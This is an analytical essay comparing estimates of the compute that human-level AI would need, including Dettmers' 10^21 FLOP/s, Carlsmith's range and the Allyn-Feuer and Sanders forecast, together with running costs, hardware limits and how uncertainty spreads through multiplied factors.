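Rental prices vary far less than the estimates do. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) reported that the lowest price they found for an H100 in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour. They assumed $2.50 for a very large and efficient operation, and thought the price could not fall below about $1, which would cover only the chip and its electricity. At any price from $1 to $4.76, a system that needs 10^21 FLOP/s costs millions of dollars an hour.

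At $2 million an hour, running one system all year would cost $17.5 billion. The Apollo programme's budget, about $260 billion in 2020 dollars, would cover about 15 years of this. A government might spend that much on a machine that could do something no group of people could, but the system would be too expensive for an employer to use in place of an accountant.

The electricity alone would be too expensive. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and supporting equipment, which costs ten cents an hour. A million H100s would draw 1.4 gigawatts, 70 million times the brain's 20 watts, and use $100,000 of electricity an hour.

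These calculations overestimate how much of their peak speed chips reach, especially when running trained models. Together AI says that running a model often uses less than 10% of a chip's peak. At 5% of peak, even the 10^15 FLOP/s system would cost $40 an hour.

The main reason is that chips compute much faster than they can fetch data from memory. An H100 can do about 300 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. When a language model writes for a single user, each weight takes part in only about two operations per token, so if each weight takes up one byte, the chip's arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Serving many users at once lets the chip use each weight many times per fetch. Dettmers therefore argued in 2025 that companies can run large models cheaply only if they have many users.

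Memory could also raise the cost of running human-level AI, even if the lower compute estimates are right. In the debate over Byrnes' figure, the chip engineer calculated that a network with as many connections as the brain would need about 960 chips just to hold its weights. At $2 per chip per hour, they would cost $1,920 an hour, however little arithmetic the network did. The same chips could do enough arithmetic to run almost 1,000 copies at 10^15 FLOP/s each, which would bring the cost back to about $2 an hour per copy, but only if the copies shared their weights. Copies that each learned from their own experience, as people do, might have to store much of what they learned separately.

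### A forecast based on 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper for an Open Philanthropy contest on the probability that people would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2043. The contest defined AGI as AI that people could quickly and affordably train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders interpreted this as machines doing most human work for under $25 an hour. They listed ten conditions, estimated the probability of each assuming the earlier ones held, and multiplied the results to get 0.4%. They gave the condition about running costs 16%, the lowest of the ten.

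Allyn-Feuer and Sanders started from estimates of 10^15 to 10^16 FLOP/s for the brain and raised them by five orders of magnitude. Three of those orders account for the complexity of real neurons, based on the seven-layer network that Beniaguev and his colleagues needed to imitate one cortical cell. The other two account for the rate at which neurons compute. A neuron can fire about 100 times a second, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argue that it also computes when it doesn't fire, so counting only spikes is like measuring the size of a file by counting only the 1s.

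Both adjustments are hard to defend. Carlsmith counts more than spikes, since he separately includes the compute needed to work out when each neuron fires. The far smaller Branch-ELM imitates the same cell equally well, which removes most of the case for the other three orders of magnitude.

At $2.50 per chip, 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s costs $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour, so the cost has to fall by at least five orders of magnitude. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider four ways this could happen:

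- **Cheaper energy.** They give this less than 1%. Even if fusion power were nearly free, 100 million systems drawing a gigawatt each would release about as much heat as the Earth receives from the sun.
- **Transistors that use less energy.** They also give this less than 1%. At room temperature, changing the current through a transistor by a factor of ten takes at least 60 millivolts, and no new material or shape avoids that limit.
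- **Fewer transistors per operation.** Better chip designs might save a factor of about seven in 15 years, and 100 would be very optimistic.
- **Less computation than the brain.** They call this an entirely open question. If AGI at human cost does exist by 2043, they are more than 99% sure that this will be the reason.

To get a probability, they divide the possible requirements into ten bands, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less to 10^25 or more, and give each band 10%. They then combine these with their forecast of how much cheaper computation will become. The 16% breaks down roughly as follows:

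| FLOP/s needed | Probability | Fall in the price of computation needed | Probability | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or less | 10% | 10 times | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10^17 | 10% | 100 times | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10^18 | 10% | 1,000 times | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^19 | 10% | 10,000 times | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10^20 or more | 60% | more than 10,000 times | close to zero | close to zero |

Most of the 16% comes from the top row. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough with suitable software. If the top row were given 50% instead of 10%, it alone would contribute 49%. But 50% may be too high for a forecast about 2043, since Carlsmith asks what the right software could do, and the first human-level systems may use compute very inefficiently.

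Even so, raising the condition's probability from 16% to 49% would only triple the final forecast, to about 1.2%. The forecast is so low mainly because it multiplies ten probabilities together, and the estimate of the brain's compute matters less.

#### The replies

Paul Christiano raised several objections besides the one about self-driving cars, including that the compute needed to imitate a neuron precisely is a poor guide to how much useful computation the neuron does. One of the two authors replied that they did not think a machine had to simulate neurons precisely. The paper's range does allow for designs that need much less compute, but it is still centred on an estimate that comes from precise imitation.

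Christiano also checked the figure against the energy limit on erasing bits. If a 16-bit operation erases at least 16 bits, then 10^20 operations a second need at least 5 watts, a quarter of the brain's power, and 10^21 need at least 48 watts, more than twice the brain's power. The author replied that an operation need not erase 16 bits, because a computer that keeps one of the two numbers it multiplies can recover the other from the product. This is broadly right in theory, although rounding the product still loses some information.

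The same author conceded that he could easily be persuaded to lower the brain estimate by one or two orders of magnitude, partly because a smaller network might be able to imitate the neuron. He calculated that lowering it this much would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. According to the paper's table, lowering it by three orders of magnitude, about the reduction that the Branch-ELM achieved, would raise the 16% to 45%.

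Christiano objected to the multiplication as well. The list includes, for example, a 70% chance of avoiding a war that delays AGI past 2043. He saw this as one more reason to expect a later date, and thought a fair list would also include reasons to expect an earlier one. He considered the most important of these to be that AI could speed up AI research. He also thought a human-equivalent system at $25 an hour would nearly settle the question, regardless of the other conditions.

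In a separate discussion, another forecaster told the pair that running costs should grow more slowly than training costs. Under DeepMind's rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, a training run with a million times more compute produces a model with about 1,000 times more parameters, and each token takes about 1,000 times more compute to generate. This is a good reason to expect running costs to stay manageable for language models, but it doesn't apply to a system that has to reproduce what neurons do.

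### Dettmers on physical limits

About five years after his original post, Dettmers went further, writing on the forum LessWrong (as tim_dettmers) that AGI would be "physically impossible with classical computers". By AGI he meant a system that responds as a competent person would, without silly mistakes. For a system that could make such mistakes and only had to solve problems better than people on average, he largely agreed with another forecaster's more optimistic dates.

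He listed several physical limits. Nothing on a chip can be smaller than an atom, each square centimetre can shed only so much heat, and printing smaller structures causes more defects. Larger on-chip memories are slower, and signals cannot travel faster than light. He thought computers could realistically gain two more orders of magnitude of capability, with perhaps one or two more from networks that can be split better across many machines.

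Dettmers expected clusters to reach a maximum useful size because communication between chips scales poorly. In existing networks, he wrote, doubling the number of chips sometimes doubled the training time. Clusters have since grown. In 2020 Microsoft announced a machine for OpenAI with 10,000 graphics chips, which would total about 10^18 FLOP/s if each chip matched a V100. The peak speed of Colossus in 2025 was about 200 times higher, so by that measure the industry achieved his first two orders of magnitude of growth in five years. Another one or two would bring peak speed to 10^21 FLOP/s or more, though HPCG scores would probably remain below that.

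The speed of light is also a loose limit for a machine that only has to think as fast as a person. At 200 updates a second, a signal has five milliseconds to arrive, long enough to travel about 1,000 kilometres through optical fibre. Moving enough data in that time is much harder than covering the distance.

He compared this with the brain, which packs its computing into a small volume and runs on 20 watts. He argued that silicon that dense would overheat and that nobody could manufacture it. This makes a portable artificial brain unlikely, but a machine in a warehouse doesn't have to be that dense.

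His one exception was quantum computing. If the cost of correcting errors grew slowly enough, he thought quantum computers might overtake classical ones in 2035 and become enormously more powerful by 2037. Otherwise, he expected people would never build AGI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders are more doubtful, estimating a 0.3% chance that any alternative to the transistor will be cheap and widespread enough to run AGI by 2043.

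In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, Dettmers argues that computers are running out of ways to improve, and he no longer relies on an estimate of the brain's compute. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient, but data still has to travel to where the chip uses it, and memory already takes up most of a modern chip's area. He says a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10^19 operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough.

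He says that graphics chips' performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that manufacturers have since relied on one-time improvements, such as faster memory and 8-bit and then 4-bit arithmetic. He expects improvements in how companies connect chips within a rack to run out in 2026 or 2027. Every further step in AI would then require exponentially more spending, so he expects scaling to last only one or two more years.

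Figures that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders collected for Nvidia's eight-chip systems allow a partial check:

| System | Year | 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar | Transistors per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 5.5 × 10^9 | 0.9 million |
| A100 | 2020 | 2.2 × 10^10 | 1.9 million |
| H100 | 2023 | 4.6 × 10^10 | 1.8 million |

The speeds of the A100 and H100 systems include a feature that doubles peak speed by skipping some zeros. Without it, performance per dollar still rose about fourfold in six years. All the speeds are for 16-bit arithmetic, so lower precision doesn't explain the gain. Dettmers is therefore wrong that progress stopped around 2018, but the last column supports his broader point, because transistors per dollar stopped rising after 2020. The B200 continues the pattern. It is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 at 16 bits, but it joins two large pieces of silicon and draws 1,000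 watts instead of 700.

### Unused capacity

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level graphics-chip programs at Together AI, replied to Dettmers within days. According to Together AI's summary, he accepts that hardware has real limits but thinks current systems are far from them. He argues that existing chips are underused, which leaves a lot of room for better software, that 4-bit training could add more, and that developers trained today's models on older and smaller clusters. He adds that current models are already useful for difficult work, including writing fast graphics-chip programs under human guidance.

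Based on his utilisation figures, reaching 100% would make the same chips five times as productive in training, up from 20% utilisation, and 20 times as productive in running a model, up from 5%. Nobody will reach 100%, partly because chips spend much of their time waiting for data, as Dettmers points out. Software can reduce the waiting but not eliminate it. Together AI also sells computing, so it has an interest in the optimistic view.

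Dylan Patel, founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the larger claim in Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis* that designing models, software and chips together can turn a series of twofold gains into a hundredfold one. Dettmers and Fu later appeared together on a podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?*, where the developments to watch in 2026 included new kinds of hardware and alternatives to the transformer. Dettmers had described the transformer in his essay as close to physically optimal.

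Even the most optimistic of these gains would not make 10^21 FLOP/s affordable. A hundredfold improvement would lower the cost from $2 million an hour to $20,000. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders calculate that hardware would become about 38 times more cost-effective in 15 years if recent progress continued. Combining both gains in full would lower the cost to about $530 an hour, still 20 times their threshold, and the two gains probably overlap.

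If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, a single H100 from 2023 already supplies the needed computation, and an end to progress in graphics chips would do little to prevent human-level AI. The main obstacles would be memory and the missing software. The limits Dettmers describes could rule out human-level AI only if it needs far more than 10^15 FLOP/s, and his 2025 essay gives no new estimate of the requirement.

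## How wide the range of estimates should be

An estimate is overconfident if its author had too little evidence to exclude the other possibilities, even if the estimate later proves correct. Dettmers' "at least 10^21 FLOP/s" is arguably overconfident because it excludes every lower figure, including all of Carlsmith's range, based on one formula and with no stated probability.

A commenter in an online discussion of Dettmers' post drew this distinction and thought "overconfident" was the fairer criticism. As evidence that other people were far less sure, the commenter cited the same Metaculus forecast that Byrnes compared with his own estimate.

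### The Metaculus forecast

When the commenter looked, the forecasters' median was 6.2 × 10^17 FLOP/s. They put a quarter of the probability below 3.9 × 10^15 and a quarter above 4.1 × 10^20, so the middle half of the forecast covered five orders of magnitude. Dettmers' lower bound was in the top quarter, which means the forecasters saw at least a 75% chance that the requirement was below it.

The question is still open. By autumn 2025, 126 people had answered Metaculus' *What will the necessary computational power to replicate human mental capability turn out to be?* (2019), and the median had fallen to about a quarter of the commenter's figure:

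| Forecast | Lower quartile, FLOP/s | Median, FLOP/s | Upper quartile, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the commenter cited it | 3.9 × 10^15 | 6.2 × 10^17 | 4.1 × 10^20 |
| Metaculus, autumn 2024 | 6.8 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 4.3 × 10^19 |
| Metaculus, February 2025 | 3.6 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^17 | 3.1 × 10^19 |
| Metaculus, autumn 2025 | 3.5 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^17 | 5.4 × 10^19 |

The middle half of the forecasters' distribution is about as wide as before. In autumn 2025 they also put a 7.0% probability on less than 10^12 FLOP/s and 4.1% on more than 10^26, so a range of 14 orders of magnitude still left out about 11% of the probability. Interpolating between these values puts roughly a third of the probability in Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 and 15% to 20% above 10^21.

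The question's definition makes these numbers hard to interpret. *How many FLOPS for human-level AGI?* (Aguirre, 2019) asks forecasters to assume that one of three things exists by 2075: a full brain emulation, an AI that passes a strong Turing test (in which judges try to tell a machine from a person), or a computer system as intelligent as people. The system must think at about human speed. The answer will be a published estimate of its computing power, accurate to within a factor of five. Aguirre meant the question to collect estimates rather than predictions.

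A forecaster who expects brain emulation to come first might estimate 10^22 FLOP/s, while one who expects a language model might estimate 10^14, even if they agree about what neurons do. Part of the spread may therefore come from different guesses about which kind of system will arrive first. Another part comes from combining the estimates of people who disagree, each of whom may be confident in a narrow range.

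The number of forecasters adds less evidence than it seems to, because many have probably read the same few reports. Only four more people joined between February and autumn 2025. The forecasters have also had no feedback on this question, which closes in 2075. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 questions about AI progress from Metaculus in 2019, with horizons from six months to more than six years, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Accuracy on questions like these, over a few years, is weak evidence of accuracy over half a century.

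The spread of the crowd's estimates shows that many people are unsure, but it doesn't show how unsure they should be. Tracing the errors through the calculations is a better way to judge how wide the range should be.

### How errors multiply

Dettmers multiplies seven factors. Biologists know the number of neurons fairly well, but the other six are much less certain. Suppose each of these six has a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude, so that its true value has about a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 3.2 of the figure he used.

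Multiplying numbers adds their logarithms. If the six errors are independent, the squares of their standard deviations add up too, so the standard deviation of the product is

√(6 × 0.5²) = √1.5 ≈ 1.2 orders of magnitude.

If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, 90% of the probability lies within 1.645 standard deviations of the centre:

2 × 1.645 × 1.22 ≈ 4.0 orders of magnitude.

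This range is centred on Dettmers' figure and runs from 10^19 to 10^23 FLOP/s. Setting all six factors to the top of their 90% ranges, and then all six to the bottom, would give a range of almost ten orders of magnitude. That is too wide if the errors are independent, because some estimates will be too high and others too low.

Half an order of magnitude is a small margin of error for some of the factors. Dettmers' two totals for dendrites differ by a factor of 14, and his figure of 200 a second, if he means a firing rate, is probably at least 200 times too high. Mistakes in basic counts can also go uncorrected for a long time. Carlsmith mentions that neuroscientists widely accepted a ratio of ten glia to every neuron until better methods showed that the ratio was about one to one.

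On these assumptions, there is a 50% chance that the true product is below 10^21, because multiplying six best guesses gives the middle of a distribution. To say "at least 10^21" with 95% confidence, Dettmers would need a central estimate of about 10^23, which is 100 times higher. The only omission he quantifies would at most double the total.

#### When the errors are related

The calculation changes if an error in one factor tends to come with an error in another. With n factors, each with standard deviation s, and the same correlation r between every pair, the standard deviation of the product is

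s × √(n × (1 + (n − 1) × r)).

A correlation of 0 means the errors are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means they always move together. Dettmers' formula contains one obvious case of related errors. He uses five time steps twice, for the same reason, so if five is too high, the error enters the total twice.

| How the six errors are related | Standard deviation, orders of magnitude | 90% range, orders of magnitude |
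|---|---|---|
| Two of them always cancel | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| All independent | 1.2 | 4.0 |
| Two always move together | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| Correlation of 0.3 between every pair | 1.9 | 6.4 |
| All move together | 3.0 | 9.9 |

Differences in two factors can cancel when the factors divide up the same thing. For example, counting a neuron's main dendrites more finely gives more dendrites but fewer branches on each, so the product hardly changes.

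Positive correlation is probably more common in estimates of the brain. Carlsmith reasons that if synapses do complicated computing that no program can simplify, dendrites probably do too. He also has the impression that experts tend to favour either simplicity or complexity throughout. An author who favours complexity will then choose high values for several factors at once, and one who favours simplicity will choose low ones. Either estimate can be wrong by many orders of magnitude even though each choice looks reasonable.

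### The parallel with alien civilisations

The same problem arises with the much older Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation stays detectable. Many published estimates are large, yet astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, a conflict known as the Fermi paradox. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that the paradox comes mostly from using a single number for each factor, which amounts to claiming complete certainty about all of them.

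They illustrate this with nine factors that multiply to give the chance of intelligent life around any one star. Each factor could be anything from 0 to 0.2, with all values equally likely. Using the middle value of 0.1 for each gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means an average of 100 stars with intelligent life, and the chance of having none is

e^(−100) ≈ 3.7 × 10^(−44).

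When they instead drew each factor at random from its range, and repeated this many times, the galaxy was empty in about 21% of cases. Using a single number for each factor had made this outcome look impossible.

Sandberg and colleagues then picked a value for each factor at random from published estimates, multiplied the values together and repeated the process. The median was 100 civilisations and the mean was 53 million, but there was a 30% chance of fewer than one. When they used wider ranges, based on their own judgement of what scientists know about each factor, that chance rose to 52%.

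The inputs to the usual method, which counts spikes at synapses, can be recombined in a similar way. Authors have used 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, rates of 0.1 to 200 spikes a second, and 1 to 1,000 operations per spike at a synapse. Multiplying the lowest values gives 10^13 FLOP/s, and multiplying the highest gives 2 × 10^20. The top of this range is doubtful, because 200 spikes a second is closer to a neuron's maximum rate than its average. Still, the range covers seven orders of magnitude without including Dettmers' method.

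For a product with a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude, the mean is about 50 times the median, because a few very high values dominate the average. Someone who reports the mean will therefore give a much higher estimate of the compute required than someone who reports the median, even if they agree about the brain.

The comparison has limits, because nothing about the brain is as uncertain as the rate at which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues consider that rate uncertain by at least 200 orders of magnitude, and it accounts for most of their result. Even when they set every other factor to its most optimistic published value, they found a 41% chance of fewer than one civilisation. The nearest equivalent for the brain is the compute needed per neuron, which ranges from 100 FLOP/s at the bottom of Carlsmith's range to 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s for the seven-layer network that imitates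 a cortical cell. This difference of eight orders of magnitude comes from a choice between models, which a standard deviation for each factor doesn't capture.

### Doubt about the formula itself

So far the calculation has allowed for wrong numbers in a correct formula. The formula may also be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, deal with this kind of model uncertainty in assessments of catastrophic risk. An expert who calculates the probability of an event X really gives its probability on the assumption that the argument, A, is sound. The overall probability is

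P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

The vertical bar means "given that". In their example, a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Suppose the report's argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

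The physicist Michelangelo Mangano, for example, spoke of a chance below 10^(−40) that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues in response that any upper bound on the risk must consist mostly of the chance that the safety assessment is flawed.

Ord and colleagues divide the possible flaws into those of theory, model and calculation. Their example of a failed theory is Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. He based it on how heat escapes from the planet and did not know that radioactive decay produces more. His range allowed for a factor of two, but the Earth is over 100 times as old as his upper figure. Their example of a failed model is the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, which produced 15 megatons instead of the predicted four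 to eight. The designers understood the physics but had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium.

All three kinds of flaw could affect Dettmers' estimate. A machine may not need to imitate neurons at all, which would be a flaw in the theory. Multiplying synapses by branches may be the wrong way to model a neuron. And his calculation combines time steps as long as a video frame with 200 updates a second.

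Carlsmith shows how large an error in the model can be by applying the method of counting parts to a V100 chip, as if nobody knew how it worked. The chip has about 2 × 10^10 transistors and runs at about 10^9 cycles a second, so allowing one operation per transistor per cycle gives 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. It performs about 10^14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is about 200,000 times too high. He adds that if we don't know whether a simple model could do the brain's work, the method could just as easily give a figure that is too low.

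#### Applying the formula to 10^21

Let X be the claim that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough for human-level AI. If Dettmers' argument is sound and its result has a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude, X has a probability of about 0.05%. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the argument is sound, and that if it isn't, X is as likely as not. Then

P(X) = 0.0005 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 ≈ 10%.

A modest doubt about the formula makes X about 200 times more likely. The result would barely change if the 0.05% were ten times smaller, so refining the numbers in the formula adds almost no support for a claim this strong.

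Ord and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of doubt can raise or lower a probability. It raises very low probabilities, lowers very high ones, and has little effect on those in between. It therefore weakens the claim of "at least 10^21" FLOP/s much more than it weakens Carlsmith's judgement that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough.

They also point out that a second argument reduces the doubt if it is independent of the first. Another count of synapses therefore adds little, while an argument from the brain's energy supply adds more, because it relies on different facts.

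### Combining several models

Someone who doesn't know which model is right can give each one a weight and combine their distributions. The following example uses three models of how much compute a brain-like program would need, each with a standard deviation of 1.2 orders of magnitude:

- **Spikes at synapses**, centred on 10^15 FLOP/s. Reading Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 as a 90% range gives this centre and width.
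- **Precise copies of every neuron**, centred on 10^18, about what the Branch-ELM would need.
- **Dettmers' formula**, centred on 10^21.

The weights are only for illustration. The models, in the order above, have weights of 60%, 30% and 10% in the first column of figures and 40%, 30% and 30% in the second.

| Result of the combination | Weights 60/30/10 | Weights 40/30/30 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10^16 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s |
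| 90% range | 2 × 10^13 to 10^21 FLOP/s | 4 × 10^13 to 10^22 FLOP/s |
| Chance that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough | 30% | 20% |
| Chance that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough | 63% | 44% |
| Chance that more than 10^21 is needed | 5% | 15% |

Each model has a 90% range of four orders of magnitude, but combining them gives a range of about eight. Uncertainty about which model to use therefore adds as much width as uncertainty about the numbers within any one model. Tripling the weight on Dettmers' formula moves the median by one and a half orders of magnitude but widens the range by less than one, so the case for a wide range is stronger than the case for any particular median.

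The second set of weights happens to give results close to the Metaculus forecast. The match doesn't confirm the weights or the forecast, but it shows that a crowd could arrive at such a spread by being unsure which of a few well-known arguments to believe.

### The objections compared

The weight given to each model should depend on how strong the objections to it are and how far each objection would move the estimate. Some of the largest objections are about what Carlsmith's own methods might miss. He notes that the activity of several thousand neighbouring neurons can often be described with about ten variables, so a program might not have to follow each cell, which would lower the estimate. With more time, he would have investigated this first.

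On the high side, the neuroscientist Eric Jonas told Carlsmith that computation in dendrites could conceivably add one to five orders of magnitude to the compute needed for a simple model of the neuron. Some cells in an owl's hearing system respond to timing differences of less than ten microseconds, a hundredth of the usual one-millisecond time step. EfficientDet-D7, a network that locates each object in a picture, needs 300 times as much compute per image as the network in Carlsmith's estimate from the visual cortex.

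| Objection | Estimate it would change | Direction | Rough size, orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add synapses and branches instead of multiplying them | Dettmers | Down | 2.4 |
| Store a state instead of combining time steps | Dettmers | Down | 1.4 |
| Skip silent synapses | Dettmers | Down | 1 |
| Use the fast Fourier transform | Dettmers | Down | 1 |
| Use a smaller network to copy each neuron | Seven-layer network | Down | 3 |
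| Follow groups of neurons instead of single cells | All brain models | Down | 2 or more |
| Write a program for the task instead of simulating the brain | All brain models | Down | Unknown; about 5 for a V100 |
| Update synapses every millisecond | Carlsmith, at one FLOP per event | Up | 3 to 4 |
| Include computation in dendrites | Simple neuron models | Up | 1 to 5 |
| Use ten-microsecond time steps throughout | Models with millisecond steps | Up | 2 |
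| Raise the average firing rate from 1 to 10 a second | Carlsmith | Up | 1 |
| Include glia, at the same compute per cell as neurons | All brain models | Up | Up to 0.3 |
| Match more of human vision | Visual cortex | Up | 2.5 |
| Include the chemistry inside cells | All brain models | Up | Unknown |

These sizes can't simply be added together, because some of them depend on others. The fast Fourier transform speeds up a convolution, so it saves nothing once a program has replaced the convolution with a stored state. If a program updates every synapse each millisecond, the firing rate has almost no effect on the compute it needs.

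The objections whose effects are known mostly bring the estimates closer together. Byrnes' three cuts lower Dettmers' figure to about 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, while updating synapses every millisecond raises the simplest count to between 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s. The range should still extend well in both directions because the effects of the other two objections are unknown. Better programs could need far less compute than any brain model, but the requirement could also be far higher if nobody can simplify the brain's chemistry.

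With so many ways for the requirement to be higher, it may seem likely that at least one of them is right. Carlsmith lists eight specific ways in which his range could be too low. If each had an independent 10% chance of being right, the chance that at least one was right would be

1 − 0.9^8 ≈ 57%.

If the objections were all right or wrong together, the chance that at least one is right would be only 10%. He expects some of them to be related, and some have counterparts that would lower the estimate, since a firing rate or a time step could be wrong in either direction. The chance of a much higher requirement is therefore less than 57%. But if one of these objections is right, several others probably are too, so the increase could be larger than any single row in the table suggests.

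### A lower bound for one author, almost an upper bound for another

Dettmers thinks human-level AI needs at least 10^21 FLOP/s, while Carlsmith puts the chance that it needs more than that at less than 10%. Dettmers gave no probability, but if "at least" means he was 90% sure, he would put the same chance at 90%.

Dettmers and Carlsmith arrive at 10^21 FLOP/s in unrelated ways. Dettmers multiplies together figures for the parts of a neuron, and he treats the result as a minimum because he left other parts out. Carlsmith treats the number as a likely maximum, partly because it is about the most that an ideal computer doing 8-bit arithmetic could achieve on the brain's energy supply. Either argument could be wrong without any error in the other.

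The evidence justifies assigning some probability to a requirement above 10^21 FLOP/s, as Carlsmith does. Equal weights for the higher and lower estimates would put that probability at 50%, which is too high because a much smaller network can imitate the cortical neuron and the case for multiplying synapses by branches is weak.

### The same test for low estimates

Low estimates can be overconfident too. Moravec's 10^14 calculations a second is also a point estimate, and uncertainty about just the ratio between the brain and the retina makes it uncertain by three orders of magnitude. Claiming that human-level AI certainly needs at most 10^14 would be as poorly supported as claiming that it certainly needs at least 10^21.

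Carlsmith's range is better but easy to misread. He says its limits are neither principled nor fully independent. He started with one FLOP for each spike at a synapse, then checked whether allowing 10 or 100 times more would cover various complications. This is partly why his estimates for synapses, firing decisions and learning all have the same upper limit of 10^17 FLOP/s, so their agreement is not three separate confirmations.

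The range is also narrower than his overall uncertainty, so presenting it as everything he considers possible would make him sound far more certain than he is.

Byrnes stated probabilities, so his estimate is easier to test. Suppose the three factors behind his 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s (synapses, firing rate and FLOP per event) each have a standard deviation of half an order of magnitude. The chance that an RTX 4090 has enough FLOP/s is then about 69%. If an efficient program needs 100 times less, as he believes, the chance rises above 99%.

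He gave 75%, which leaves considerable room for other mistakes, including mistakes about memory. By the formula from *Probing the Improbable*, someone would reach 75% by giving his argument about a 70% chance of being sound and otherwise accepting the Metaculus crowd's chance of roughly 20%. A 70% chance is a lot of trust in an argument that uses a factor of 100 he admits he doesn't justify. But stating a probability makes clear how often he expects to be wrong, unlike giving a lower bound without one.

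### Whether a wide range is useful

A range of eight orders of magnitude can still help answer whether a particular amount of compute is enough. The range runs from a fraction of a single chip to more than the world's largest computing sites can provide. With the first set of weights in the example above, there is a 63% chance that 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. That is the peak speed of 100 H100s, which a small company can rent. A government deciding whether to prepare for human-level AI can use that probability without knowing the exact requirement.

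Experiments that test how much detail a neuron model needs would narrow the range far more than better counts of cells. If scientists measured one of Dettmers' six uncertain factors exactly, the 90% range from his formula would shrink only from 4.0 to 3.7 orders of magnitude. Finding out which of the three models is right would cut the combined range from about eight orders of magnitude to four.

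Carlsmith defends best guesses for a similar reason. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, he says he aims to make reasonable guesses from inconclusive evidence, not to settle the question. He accepts that we can't rule out that learning takes a huge amount of compute, because nobody understands how the brain learns, but he warns against making a huge amount the best guess for that reason.

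A wide range can seem cautious but still have the wrong centre and imply high confidence about the part that affects a decision. The ten equal bands that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used are wider than the combined range above, yet they give only a 10% chance that 10^16 FLOP/s is enough, while the two sets of weights give 49% and 33%. Most of the bands' width is above 10^17, where the evidence is weakest.

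The biological anchors forecast failed for a different reason. Cotra's hypotheses about training compute covered more than ten orders of magnitude, but an error in a separate input, the rate of algorithmic progress, still made her forecast date wrong.

Estimates of running compute may have a similar weakness. All three models in the combination count neurons or their parts. If that is the wrong basis for an estimate, all three will be wrong in the same direction, and changing their weights won't correct the error. Estimates based on working systems, such as language models and self-driving cars, don't share this assumption, so they offer a separate check on the central estimate.
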